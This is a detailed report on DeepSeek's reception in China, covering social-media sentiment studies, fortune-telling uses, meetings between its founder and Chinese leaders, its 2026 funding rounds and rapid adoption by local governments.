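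People could also be thrilled by DeepSeek without thinking about China's place in the world. ChatGPT and similar foreign services are hard to use in mainland China, so DeepSeek was the first advanced chatbot many people there had tried. It was free and did not require software to get around the country's internet controls. Some users were amazed that it could write sophisticated essays and stories, and others said it could serve as a therapist or a close friend.

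Chen Changhua reports that people searched Baidu for DeepSeek far more often than for holiday films or holiday travel, even during the festival, and takes this as a sign of its popularity with ordinary people. The searches are good evidence of curiosity but weaker evidence of popularity, because people would have typed the same word whether they wanted to download the app, check their Nvidia shares or find out why others were talking about it.

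### Fortune-telling and a village in Guangdong

Chinese users also had DeepSeek tell their fortunes, often from their *bazi*, the eight characters that traditional astrologers derive from a person's time of birth. They shared the results under labels such as "AI *xuanxue*". *Xuanxue*, once the name of a school of philosophy, is now internet slang for anything mystical. Using the term also helps users avoid moderation, because platforms often flag plain references to fortune-telling as superstition.

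For *Divination by Prompt*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched Xiaohongshu for "DeepSeek *xuanxue*" and collected 232 posts and 23,340 comments published up to 10 April 2025. They used a later DeepSeek model to sort the comments by topic and attitude, after checking its judgments on 224 comments against those of two human coders. They also interviewed 32 people, including professional fortune-tellers.

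Users mostly asked DeepSeek about love, work, exams and their luck in video games that sell random prizes. Some were following a free trend, while others were anxious about a particular event. They shared instructions for getting better readings, repeated questions to see whether the answer changed, and compared DeepSeek with other models. Among commenters who took a clear position, more believed the readings than doubted them. Li and colleagues partly attribute this to the Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept vague descriptions as specially true of themselves. Professional diviners, who also had a living to protect, objected that a machine lacks the "spiritual power" that real divination requires.

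Afra writes that people who used the chatbot for fortune-telling saw the nation's destiny changing as well as their own. The Xiaohongshu data give this little support, since the main topics were personal. But a search for *xuanxue* would miss national pride that people expressed in other words, so the two accounts may describe different groups of users.

Some admirers visited Liang's home village to look for the source of his luck. Liang grew up in Mililing, a farming village of about 700 people in Guangdong province. When he went home on New Year's Eve, the village greeted him with a red banner calling him its "hometown pride", according to The Star's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng gets hero’s welcome* (2025). Onmanorama (2025) reported up to 10,000 visitors almost every day over the holiday and listed the four-storey house of Liang's grandfather among the sights. Some people took home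 stones, soil and leaves, and masters of *feng shui*, the traditional art of placing buildings well, came to study the site of the family home.

Alice Yan reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the local government then paid to renovate the village. Nobody has explained how the figure of 10,000 visitors a day was calculated. Asia Business Daily's *Tourists Taking Soil Too* repeats it but credits the *South China Morning Post*, so the repetition in foreign media is not independent confirmation. Even a much smaller crowd would have been extraordinary for a place of that size, but tourists on a week's holiday did not necessarily come out of admiration.

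### Measuring the mood on Weibo

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 86,008 Weibo posts for *Public attitudes toward DeepSeek on Chinese social media* and kept 59,679 after removing unusable ones. They used BERT, a language model that researchers can train to classify text, to label each remaining post as positive, neutral or negative. According to a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, 46.3% were positive, 39.6% neutral and 14.0% negative.

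Positive posts outnumbered negative ones by more than three to one, but they made up less than half of the total. Press reports gave a much more enthusiastic impression because they quoted the most excited users. The classifier was right about 82% of the time on 10,000 hand-labelled posts. Errors at that rate could move the percentages by several points, but they would have to fall very unevenly to reverse the balance. Sarcasm could make them that uneven, since software easily mistakes satire for praise. In *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, Zhang Bei (2025) found that satire was especially prominent when ordinary Weibo users discussed the ethics of AI.

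Positive posts were also not necessarily patriotic. Activity peaked at 2,309 posts on 27 January, when DeepSeek's app was rising to the top of Apple's American store. On 19 March, Weibo connected DeepSeek to its own AI search tool, and this product update prompted a second peak almost as high, at 1,989 posts.

Lin and colleagues found a nationalist side to the discussion of DeepSeek. Technological self-reliance and rivalry with the United States were prominent among the nine themes they identified, whereas people discussing ChatGPT were more concerned with education, writing, privacy and cheating. The comparison is imperfect because the ChatGPT discussions took place on Twitter as well as Weibo, but it suggests that Chinese users treated DeepSeek as a national matter in a way they had not treated ChatGPT.

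A separate 2025 simulation study collected 253,280 pieces of text from Weibo covering R1's first 13 days, from 20 January to 1 February. Posts numbered fewer than 500 a day until 24 January, rose rapidly from the 25th, and peaked at more than 4,000 on the 28th. Even 13 days at about the peak rate would produce only some 50,000 posts, so the total of 253,280 probably includes comments and reposts. For most of R1's first week only specialists were interested, and the wider public followed when American users and investors began to react.

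The public mood was also less uniform at the peak than later accounts suggest. Between 25 and 28 January it swung between strongly positive and strongly negative, sometimes within hours, as some users celebrated a national achievement and others questioned whether DeepSeek was as good as foreign models. Researchers sorted the discussion into six topics, including competition with America, the financial markets, users' experiences and the security of personal information.

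They then built a simulation of Weibo. About 85% of its artificial users represented ordinary people, 10% experts and 5% institutions. Each had interests and emotional tendencies based on the real posts, and an ordinary user reposted a post if its emotional intensity and the user's engagement both passed a fixed threshold. Ordinary users were the most enthusiastic group, especially about competition with America, which the researchers read as a sign of national pride. Everyone's enthusiasm eventually faded.

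The simulation adds little evidence for either conclusion because the researchers built much of both conclusions into it. They designed ordinary users to be more emotional than experts and more interested in competition, and they made feelings fade by a fixed amount at every step. The real posts are better evidence, but they stop on 1 February, too early to show how long the excitement lasted.

### Did DeepSeek make people prouder or more trusting?

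No study of DeepSeek's reception shows that it raised national pride, because none asked similar people about their national pride before and after January 2025, or told some people about DeepSeek and not others. Several studies came close enough to one of these designs to be useful.

Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang interviewed 20 regular AI users in Shanghai between January and March 2025 for Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*. Seventeen strongly preferred Chinese chatbots, rarely for technical reasons. A teacher who chose Doubao, made by TikTok's owner ByteDance, said that using a Chinese chatbot felt like "supporting our own team". If DeepSeek had inspired this pride, rivals such as Doubao were benefiting too.

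The interviewees' trust in a chatbot depended on what they were asking it. A graduate student used DeepSeek to keep personal information from the American government, but complained about the university to ChatGPT so that the Chinese government would not find out. A lawyer said that Chinese models seemed to have "a cultural or political filter" and gave stock answers about the government's failings. These people could be both proud and wary of Chinese AI, which a survey with a single question about trust would not show. Twenty volunteers from one rich city cannot represent the country, and Qu and Wang have no earlier interviews showing what they thought before R1.

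Experiments offer better evidence about causes. Cheng (2026), in *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, reports a survey experiment in which reminders of a foreign technological threat made people feel less positive about a foreign AI system. In another experiment, Cheng described the same AI model to different people as domestic, as the product of a rival power, or as the work of an international open-source community, so any difference in their opinions had to come from the label. Cheng concludes that people judge AI partly by the country it represents. *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* similarly reports that Chinese internet users randomly chosen to be reminded of the AI competition with America or of American sanctions became more willing to share their data with private companies, probably because of nationalism.

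All three experiments measured how national rivalry or a national label affects attitudes to technology and the companies behind it. The claim about DeepSeek is the reverse, that a technology affected national feeling. The experiments make it likely that news of a Chinese victory over American sanctions made people friendlier towards Chinese AI companies, but they do not show that anyone became prouder of China. None of them tested the effect of news about R1.

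Surveys of individual groups suggest that many users thought about DeepSeek in practical terms. *Adoption, usage patterns, and perceptions of DeepSeek among medical interns* covers 228 interns at a Chinese teaching hospital who used it. About 41.7% were optimistic about it, 44.7% neutral and 13.6% pessimistic, and nearly two thirds thought its advantages and disadvantages for their studies were roughly balanced. *From “usefulness” to “dependence”* cites research on Chinese university students in which usefulness, ease of use and price predicted whether they intended to use DeepSeek, while social influence made no significant difference. Social influence in such surveys usually means the opinions of friends and teachers, so the result is evidence against the idea that students were simply following others, but it doesn't rule out patriotism.

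Chinese optimism about AI also has sources other than DeepSeek. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* cites the country's rapid modernisation, public confidence that the government keeps AI under strict control, and the censorship of some bad news about AI. An optimistic answer in a 2025 survey could reflect any of these.

### The doubters

*Xinmin Weekly* printed doubts about DeepSeek in the same issue as its cover story about *Nezha 2*. One article said that R1 proved only that Liang could make a model roughly as good as OpenAI's latest (Xinmin Weekly, 2025). It also reported that journalists had asked DeepSeek's chatbot to write a hard question for Liang. The chatbot's question was whether the company's low costs came from shrinking its models and from cheap computing power that High-Flyer had stockpiled early, which would make the achievement financial rather than technical.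 According to the magazine, this question captured most of the controversy around DeepSeek.

The part about stockpiled chips is a fair challenge, because the famous $6 million figure covers only V3's final training run. The part about shrinking is weaker, since V3 is a very large model. Another page of the issue reported that DeepSeek invented people and events, which took a reporter a great deal of time to check, but still rated it the best free AI available. These sceptical passages ran in a Shanghai news magazine in February 2025, which shows that journalists could question the hype in print, at least on technical grounds.

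Business leaders were more careful. Kai-Fu Lee, the head of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, praised DeepSeek's technical breakthrough in an interview with Bloomberg on 20 March, but compared it to the core of the Windows operating system, which is of little use to most people without the software around it. Lee argued that Chinese firms would have trouble getting value from DeepSeek until someone connected it to their data and built applications on top. The argument was reasonable, but 01.AI had just launched a product that did this, so Lee had good reason both to praise DeepSeek and to call it incomplete.

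In *Understanding user experience in generative AI application*, Zhou and Zhou (2026) studied Chinese reviews of DeepSeek and found that users praised its performance and the emotional support it gave but were frustrated by its unstable servers. Chen Changhua had no doubt that DeepSeek had lifted national confidence, but saw no clear sign by mid-February that it had lifted consumer confidence.

Most people may not have been paying attention to national destiny at all. The reader in China who told Afra that they had seen little new optimism wondered whether the change in mood extended beyond technology circles. They pointed to an interview with Xu Jilin, a historian in Shanghai who, by the reader's account, believes that young people today have little interest in grand theories and care more about the practical side of daily life. The reader added that slower economic growth had probably lowered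 young people's expectations.

Xu was talking about a generation, not about DeepSeek, and one reader's impression is weak evidence about more than a billion people. But Xu's description fits what young users of Xiaohongshu did with the chatbot. They asked it about their exams and love lives, while commentators were calling it the key to the nation's fate.

### V4 and the end of the surprise

People were still using the phrase long after the holiday. On 19 December 2025 the organisers of an annual review of the Chinese language named DeepSeek the domestic word of the year. Xinmin Weekly (2026) marked the choice by quoting people in the industry who felt that others still underestimated DeepSeek's "national destiny-level" influence. Because a word of the year reflects what people have already talked about, DeepSeek's next major model was a better test of whether they were still excited.

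DeepSeek released a preview of that model, V4, on 24 April 2026. Investors hardly reacted. Reuters, carried by the Deccan Herald, contrasted this with the sell-off of January 2025 and quoted Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, who said V4 had followed "a rather predictable path". By then investors expected cheap and efficient Chinese models. V4 was a clear improvement on its predecessors but did not clearly beat the other leading open-weight models, and Chinese rivals such as Kimi and Qwen had narrowed the gap.

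The flat market is weak evidence of how Chinese people felt. Share prices move when investors learn something they did not expect, so the market would be flat if everybody already believed that Chinese companies could build excellent models. The pride of 2025 could then have remained as strong, or even become habitual.

There is much less evidence about opinion inside China. Trivium China, a firm that analyses Chinese policy, reported in *DeepSeek’s latest model underwhelms* (2026) that V4 "landed flat" after very high expectations, clearly trailed the best American models and might not beat its main Chinese competitors. Trivium linked to two WeChat posts, which show that some Chinese commentators were disappointed with the product but not how many people agreed. None of the Weibo studies covers V4.

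People could still see V4 as a national achievement because DeepSeek had adapted it to run on Huawei's chips. Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with CCTV, had presented the model's long delay as a sign of a strategic shift towards Chinese hardware, according to a Bloomberg report listed by Toolradar. A 2026 essay in openDemocracy describes the founders of Huawei and DeepSeek as heroes who, in Chinese eyes, defend the country's pride and destiny. DeepSeek no longer had to beat every other model to be seen this way, and by 2026 it was sharing the attention with Chinese competitors that its success had encouraged.

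## How China's leaders embraced the founder

Liang Wenfeng met China's premier before most Chinese people had heard of DeepSeek. On the afternoon of 20 January 2025, Li Qiang chaired a symposium in Zhongnanhai, the leadership's compound in Beijing, and Liang was one of nine guests who spoke. DeepSeek had released R1 at about noon that day. Four weeks later Liang attended a far more prominent meeting with Xi Jinping, but state media did not name him as a speaker. Only the second invitation can have been a response to DeepSeek's success abroad.

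### The premier's nine guests

Li had called the January meeting to hear opinions on his draft government work report, the annual statement of policies and targets that the premier delivers to the national legislature in March. Regions and ministries also comment on the draft. According to a state television report translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the guests included the party secretary of Zhejiang University, where Liang had studied, an executive of the bank ICBC, two robotics experts, a hospital's deputy director and a champion gymnast. Liang was the only guest from a company that builds large language models.

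State television summarised the nine guests' speeches only collectively, as praise for the past year's achievements and suggestions for the next. Li then spoke about fiscal policy, household incomes and the need for technology to drive growth, but the report includes no remark from him about AI or DeepSeek. The guest list is also slightly uncertain. Geopolitechs identifies one speaker, Zhang Hui, as a director of the Bank of China, while ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* describes him as an economist at Peking University.

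R1 had been public for only a few hours when Liang spoke, and excitement about it began days later. Officials must have chosen their guests before that day, so they were probably not reacting to R1 or to foreigners' praise of it. They could have known about V3, which was almost a month old, and about the low prices that had earned DeepSeek the nickname "the Pinduoduo of AI", after a discount shopping company. High-Flyer had also made Liang well known in finance. Liang may have timed R1's release for the day of the meeting, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

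ChinaTalk interpreted the invitation as political recognition of DeepSeek's critical place in Chinese AI, and noted that Liang had been chosen ahead of the heads of China's biggest technology companies. A Chinese reporter who watched the footage wrote that Liang looked so young that at first glance he could pass for a student representative.

ChinaTalk also predicted in January 2025 that recognition as a national champion could make it easier for DeepSeek to raise private and state money and win government contracts, though Liang's old interviews suggested that he was not seeking these. Recognition could also bring closer scrutiny, and perhaps a "golden share", a small government stake with special rights over the company's decisions. Some of these predictions held up better than others over the next two years.

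### In the room with Xi Jinping

Xi Jinping's symposium on 17 February was about the private sector as a whole. Relations between the party and private business had soured after regulators stopped Ant Group's share listing in 2020, and by early 2025 the economy was suffering from weak consumption, a property slump and new American tariffs. Gordon (2025), in *Not just Alibaba's Jack Ma*, reports that analysts called the meeting a "symbolic" end to the crackdown on technology companies, since the crackdown had finished years before. Larry Hu, an economist at the bank Macquarie, thought Beijing was becoming friendlier to business because a second trade war was coming.

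Six entrepreneurs spoke: the heads of Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the farming group New Hope, the chip designer Will Semiconductor, Unitree, and the phone and car maker Xiaomi. CCTV and Xinhua named the speakers but only some of the other attendees. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Liang's attendance became known through video footage and a Weibo post by Yuyuan Tantian, a CCTV affiliate. He was in the audience with the founders of Tencent, which owns WeChat, and the battery maker CATL.

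Chinese commentators used photographs to draw up seating charts and judge which companies were most in favour. By that measure Liang ranked below Wang Xingxing of Unitree, another young founder from Hangzhou, whose company had attracted far less attention from foreign investors. But the organisers seem to have chosen speakers from different industries, from pig feed to robots, and nobody from an internet or AI software company spoke, not even Tencent's Pony Ma. Liang had also addressed the premier a month earlier and dislikes publicity, so his silence in February is weak evidence that he was out of favour. It is consistent, though, with how official media celebrated DeepSeek while saying little about him.

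The invitation placed DeepSeek among the companies that the party wanted to be seen with. It brought no money or legal privilege, as far as anyone has reported, but local officials took it as a signal and hurried to associate themselves with the company. Gordon's guide to the guests still lists DeepSeek with the "up-and-comers" rather than with "national champions" such as Huawei and BYD.

When Unitree listed its shares in Shanghai in August 2026, it reserved some for investors it classed as large enterprises with which it had, or hoped for, a strategic partnership. Jinrongjie's *宇树科技IPO定价出炉，梁文锋旗下DeepSeek获战略配售* (2026) lists DeepSeek in this class beside China's biggest oil group, the power grid company for southern China, China Telecom and Tencent. DeepSeek, which had itself taken outside investment for the first time that spring, agreed to buy up to 150 million yuan of shares and hold them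 for three years.

### A different AI founder each January

On 19 January 2026 Li Qiang held the same kind of symposium, this time on the work report and the outline of the next five-year plan. Yan Junjie, founder of the AI company MiniMax, was one of the nine named speakers. The mix of speakers was much the same as the year before, and included a bank's economist, the chairman of the state electricity grid, the president of Peking University, a choreographer and a badminton player.

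Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China's Premier* counts Yan as the second person from a foundation model company to take part, after Liang. It leaves out Robin Li, who, according to ChinaTalk, attended a similar symposium in January 2024. Li's company, Baidu, makes its money from search and advertising but also builds large language models. If he is included, a different AI representative attended in each of three consecutive years.

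Three meetings are not many, but they suggest that officials reserved a place for the industry each year and gave it to someone they considered a good example. Yan was an example of commercial success rather than defiance of American controls. His company, MiniMax, had listed in Hong Kong ten days earlier, only four years after its founding, and earned more than 70% of its revenue abroad. The pattern makes Liang's invitation look less like an endorsement of one company. Without R1, his appearance before the premier might be remembered about as well as Robin Li's.

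### Passports, Paris and Huawei's chips

The drawbacks of being a national champion are harder to document than the honours because officials don't announce them. The most serious claims about them come from foreign newspapers quoting anonymous sources.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported at the end of February 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear they would reveal confidential information. It also reported that Liang had turned down an invitation to the AI summit in Paris that month. Two weeks later, the technology news site The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely, that High-Flyer was holding passports, and that the Zhejiang government was screening investors who wanted to meet the company's leaders.

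The reports about travel support each other, and the motive they describe is believable because foreign companies were suddenly willing to pay a great deal to hire DeepSeek's engineers. However, the reports do not show who gave the order. High-Flyer had its own commercial reasons for keeping its staff at home, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company is taking its own precautions or following an official instruction. The Paris story is even weaker evidence of official control. Liang seldom gives interviews and is rarely seen in public photographs, so he might well have declined without any advice from Beijing.

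The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that, after R1's release, officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on the chips. It went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei's chips for inference, the less demanding work of running a finished model. By this account, DeepSeek's next model was late because the company had tried to do what officials wanted.

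The newspaper's sources said DeepSeek was encouraged to use Huawei's chips, but did not describe a formal order. DeepSeek also had its own reason to try them. Liang had been complaining about the embargo on advanced chips since 2024, and a company that might lose access to Nvidia at any time would want an alternative. V4's ability to run on Huawei's chips is consistent with either explanation, and is little evidence of how well they work for training, where they reportedly failed.

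DeepSeek's later plans suggest that it did not want to depend on any one supplier. Mao (2026), in *上市前夜DeepSeek好忙，梁文锋登顶AI创始人财富榜*, reported in July that the company meant to spend money from a planned pre-listing round on designing its own AI chips and expanding computing centres that use Chinese hardware. It was also hiring people to build and run a data centre in Ulanqab, a cool, electricity-rich city in Inner Mongolia. Yet Nvidia still mattered in October 2026. East Money's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) relays a report by The Information that DeepSeek doubled the size of its second funding round because Nvidia's best chips were getting more expensive and because it feared an AI bubble, which could make money harder to raise later.

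### State money without votes

Liang paid for DeepSeek out of High-Flyer's profits until 2026, when the company raised outside money twice in about six months. Reports before the first round predicted that the state's main semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, would lead it. Instead, the largest investor was Liang, who put in about 20 billion yuan (roughly $3 billion) of his own money, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). A different state fund, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, contributed a little under 1 billion yuan. *就等梁文锋敲钟了* (Gelonghui, 2026) quotes someone who followed the deal as saying that many state institutions and insurers could not get in.

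| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Amount raised | about 51 billion yuan | about 105.5 billion yuan |
| Largest investors | Liang 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion, CATL 5 billion | Tencent 10 billion, CATL 10 billion |
| State investors' share of the money | about 2% | about 27% |
| National AI fund | about 1 billion yuan | about 1 billion yuan |
| Value of DeepSeek afterwards | 330 to 400 billion yuan, depending on the report | about 615.5 billion yuan |

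DeepSeek's first funding round raised about 50 billion yuan, and the second round's original target was also 50 billion. China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, explains that DeepSeek then increased that target to 80 billion and later to about 100 billion. These are successive targets for a single round, so adding them together would overstate the total. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*, adds the two separate rounds together to get about 156.5 billion yuan.

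DeepSeek has not confirmed the amounts, but company records allow a rough check. Investors in the second round hold their shares through a partnership, and Tencent owns 9.5653% of it. If Tencent paid 10 billion yuan, as reported, the partnership raised about 104.5 billion. The national AI fund invested about 1 billion directly, for a total of about 105.5 billion. The company's value after the first round is disputed, but it can be estimated in the same way. East Money's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) puts the AI fund's stake at that point at about 0.28%, and paying 0.98 billion yuan for that stake implies a company value of about 350 billion.

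Liang also kept control through the partnerships. In each round, every outside investor except the AI fund had to invest through one of them. A company 99% owned by Liang manages both partnerships and decides how they vote. First-round investors got financial information and the right to invest again, but no votes, and had to keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner. Zheng (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, confirms that second-round investors have no votes either.

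Liang directly owned 25.6% of DeepSeek after the November registration, down from 31% in the summer, according to Chuanguan News' *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026). The headline describes this as dilution. Liang kept almost all of his power to run the company, though he gave up a good deal of its future profits. Another 49.7% belongs to a partnership that DeepSeek had described as under his control in a statement for Unitree's listing. The two investors' partnerships hold 24.3% between them, and the AI fund has the remaining 0.39%.

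State-owned investors accepted these terms, and China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and the investment banks CICC and CITIC Securities joined the second round. DeepSeek, whose visitors Zhejiang officials had screened in early 2025, was screening state institutions by late 2026. Yang (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, reports that the company vetted would-be investors, rejected at least one that several fund managers had wanted to bring in, and refused almost all requests to negotiate. One state funder stayed out because its rules did not allow it to invest through such a structure.

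State companies had ordinary reasons to want DeepSeek's shares, so the jump from 2% to 27% should not be taken as the government seizing control of its champion. DeepSeek's price had risen by more than a third in the six weeks after the first round, phone operators can sell its models to their cloud customers, and CITIC Securities was already working for the company. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026) relayed a report in September that DeepSeek had hired CITIC to prepare a listing on Shanghai's exchange for technology companies.

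The AI fund is different because it invested directly and so apparently kept its votes. Its 0.39% stake is too small to outvote the other shareholders, but a golden share could be just as small, because its power comes from special rights written into an agreement. Nobody has reported that the fund has such rights, and a list of shareholders would not show them. ChinaTalk's prediction therefore remains unconfirmed.

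Shares are also only one way for a state to influence a company. DeepSeek needs regulators' approval to list in Shanghai, and it needs land, electricity and permits for its data centres. Jack Ma's control of Ant Group did not prevent regulators from stopping its listing. Liang's voting power protects him far more from his investors, including the state-owned ones, than from the government.

### What Liang has said for himself

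Official writers presented DeepSeek as proof of what the Chinese system can do, a view that has some basis in Liang's own words. He gave the outlet Waves two long interviews in 2023 and 2024, before he became famous. In the first, he attributed the move into AI mostly to curiosity and said that anyone looking for a commercial reason would struggle to find one. In the second, he talked more about China. He argued that Chinese technology companies had spent decades applying other people's inventions, that the country could not remain a follower in AI for ever, and that it should contribute more to the world's technology as it grew richer. He thought a lack of confidence held Chinese innovation back more than a lack of capital.

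Liang's view is a kind of techno-nationalism, and a *People's Daily* commentator could have used most of it. But Liang was criticising Chinese companies for copying too much, whereas official writers praised DeepSeek for showing that the system already worked. Liang also wanted to take part in the same work as American researchers, and said little about defeating them. Geopolitechs notes that he regards open-source release as a cultural choice as well as a technical one, and expects AGI within our lifetimes. The official commentaries embraced the openness enthusiastically but mostly did not discuss AGI.

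Liang hardly spoke in public after January 2025, which left other people free to speak for him, as someone had done by forging the New Year's Eve reply. The next long statement attributed to him came from leaked transcripts of a meeting with potential investors in May 2026. The meeting lasted almost four hours, and the transcripts spread widely on Chinese social media that July. Feng (2026), writing in the *South China Morning Post*, reports that Liang kept returning to "restraint" in business, by which he meant low margins, prices that earn a reasonable profit, and models that anyone can use. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcripts are genuine.

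The 2025 forgery is good reason to be careful with viral transcripts in which Liang sounds modest and quotable, but in this case there is some independent support. A month before the transcripts appeared, one of Jiang's sources said that Liang had repeatedly told investors at the May meeting that he was pursuing AGI. The source quoted him as saying that DeepSeek wanted to do "anything relevant to enhance the intelligence" of its models and had no interest in anything else. This makes it likely that the transcript gives the gist of what he said, but doesn't confirm its wording.

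Feng suggests that the transcripts resonated because Chinese culture values humility, discipline and long-term ambition. Investors had a more practical reason to read them closely, because Liang told them that their returns came second, but they invested anyway. By late October, Liang was the seventh-richest person in China on the Hurun list, with 280 billion yuan.

DeepSeek has since become more conventional. Liang once said that he was in no hurry to list the company and that listing was not the purpose. By November 2026 it had a chief financial officer from the investment industry and, according to market reports, planned to file its prospectus by the end of the year and begin trading in 2027. In September Liang told investors that customers had stayed despite price increases and that annual revenue was running at $1 billion, more than double the rate of a few months before. These changes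 are consistent with his stated aim, since training better models is expensive. But the investors now include much of Chinese industry and several arms of the state, and once the shares trade publicly he will have to explain "restraint" to many more shareholders who had no say in it.

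## The rush to install DeepSeek in offices, hospitals and companies

Chinese government offices reopened on 5 February 2025 after the Lunar New Year holiday. By the early hours of 8 February, the Shenzhen district of Longgang had R1 running on its own network. China Brief's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* cites a count by the Chinese technology think tank Zhiding, according to which at least 72 provincial and city governments had installed DeepSeek's models by early March. Hospitals and companies adopted the models just as quickly.

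### A free model and a machine to run it on

R1 was free, and it gave government offices control over where their data went, which an ordinary chatbot could not. An office that handles residents' records can't safely paste them into another company's website, but it can run an open-weight model on the government extranet, a private network that links agencies. Chen Geng, who manages infrastructure at Guangzhou's government data office, said DeepSeek's openness made AI easier to adopt at every level from province to county, according to *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech* (Jiang, Li and Yuan, 2025).

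Buyers still had to pay for hardware, and the full version of R1 is far too large for a single chip. Suppliers therefore sold "all-in-one machines", servers with the chips, the model and some basic software already installed. ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, a newsletter issue based on an investigation by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, describes these machines as the usual way for local governments and state companies to get DeepSeek. The biggest sellers, such as H3C and a subsidiary of Inspur, already had good relations with the buyers. Selling machines also suited a market where many customers dislike paying for software.

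Buyers with less money could choose "distilled" versions, smaller models trained to imitate R1's answers. DeepSeek had made these by retraining two open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. An office that announced it was running DeepSeek might have been running a modified American model, though few announcements included that detail.

Performance appraisals gave local officials their own reason to hurry. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, reports in *政府数智化转型发展研究报告 (2025 年)* (2026) that provinces commonly count progress on digital policy among the core measures in these appraisals. Most digital projects take years to show results, but an office could install DeepSeek and announce it within a week.

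### Seventy "employees" in Shenzhen

Shenzhen had been putting AI into its offices well before R1. Global Times' *Local govt departments in China deploy DeepSeek models to aid govt work* (2025) reported on 10 February that its Longgang district had launched 34 government AI applications since 2024 using other Chinese models. In December 2024 the city had offered up to 50 million yuan a year to open public services and other settings to AI products. Longgang's early start with DeepSeek owed a lot to this existing programme.

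The district made R1 available to more than 20,000 civil servants and added a DeepSeek assistant for businesses to WeChat, according to Xinhua's *Chinese cities embrace DeepSeek-powered services to accelerate smart governance* (2025). On 16 February Shenzhen offered the model to all its districts and departments. The city also began testing Shen Xiao i, an assistant that answers residents' questions about policies and public services. Hong Kong's Legislative Council Secretariat (2025) reports that the assistant draws on more than 90,000 policy documents and 680,000 questions and answers. Its accuracy in testing was close to 90%.

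Futian, the district that contains Shenzhen's city hall, attracted the most attention. On 15 February it announced on WeChat that it had put 70 "AI employees" to work, according to Global Times' *Shenzhen Futian launches DeepSeek-based AI employees and first national AI goverance regulations* (2025). Xinhua dates the launch to 18 February. The "employees" were 70 accounts on a single system. Futian had built it on Huawei's Pangu model in July 2023 and had now connected it to DeepSeek.

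The accounts covered 240 kinds of task. One corrected the format of official documents, and another turned interview records into first drafts of law enforcement papers. Others assigned jobs to departments and followed up on late ones, or searched for companies that might invest in the district. Xinhua reported that the system formatted documents with 95% accuracy, cut review time by 90% and reduced errors to below 5%. The accuracy and error figures are probably the same result stated twice. Formatting is one of the easier parts of an official's job to automate. Neither Xinhua nor the Hong Kong researchers explain how Futian measured its gains.

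Futian had settled who would answer for AI systems' errors before DeepSeek was famous. Its rules of September 2024 treat these systems as aids that cannot make decisions, and a human "guardian" must confirm anything they produce before it takes effect. According to an explanation quoted by Human Resources Online, the guardian "assumes full responsibility" and the accounts are not AI civil servants. This makes responsibility clear, but the official must find mistakes in fluent text while the district advertises how much time the system saves.

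An earlier draft of the rules had called the systems "robot employees". When Futian's human resources bureau invited comments on it, one resident worried about leaks of personal information and another about a decline in service. A third, a Mr Liu, warned that a robot employee might become uncontrollable and cause losses or injuries. The bureau accepted Liu's point and replied that the systems would work only within preset limits, under monitoring, with a procedure for stopping them in an emergency. The final version of the rules dropped the word "employee" from its title, but the word reappeared in publicity for the launch five months later.

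### What the other installations amounted to

The rush began before Xi Jinping's symposium with entrepreneurs on 17 February, though the meeting may have sped it up. By that day at least eight cities had announced DeepSeek systems. Zhengzhou had held a study session for its officials, where the city's party secretary told them all to master such models. In Dalian, more than 1,300 officials and business representatives had attended a training course.

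The cities used DeepSeek for different things. Guiyang connected it to a chatbot, a complaints hotline and an emergency dispatch system that can recommend first aid. Beijing used it to advise people registering a business, and Wuxi used it to help community workers answer legal questions, including some about domestic violence. A civil servant in Hebei named Tian told Global Times, in *Local governments, hospitals in China embrace DeepSeek* (2025), that DeepSeek drafted documents in the standard format and avoided colloquial expressions. Zhiding's count of 72 governments gives these uses equal weight, although a weak answer could kill someone who needs first aid but would only inconvenience someone registering a business.

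Some of the reported benefits are weak evidence that DeepSeek helped. Meizhou, a city in Guangdong, connected its hotline to DeepSeek on Friday 21 February. By Saturday the city was reporting on its website that callers waited 23 seconds instead of 32, and that operators resolved calls in 194 seconds instead of 254. Unless Meizhou had run an earlier trial, those figures cover about a day of use. Guangzhou reported a 43% fall in waiting times but credited DeepSeek together with "other new technologies". Xinhua cited a credit-profiling system in the city of Linyi that had helped with 3.66 billion yuan of loans, but that total dates from the system's introduction and does not separate out DeepSeek's contribution.

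Leiphone's reporting casts more doubt on the adoption figures. Suppliers told the outlet that many early buyers, mostly state companies and local governments, wanted to be able to say they had adopted DeepSeek, and gave little thought to the software or the return on their money. Companies often advertised a machine and an application as compatible before they had finished making them work together. In April, inquiries fell from hundreds a day to little more than ten. Only one leading supplier had a repeat customer, a research institute that bought two machines.

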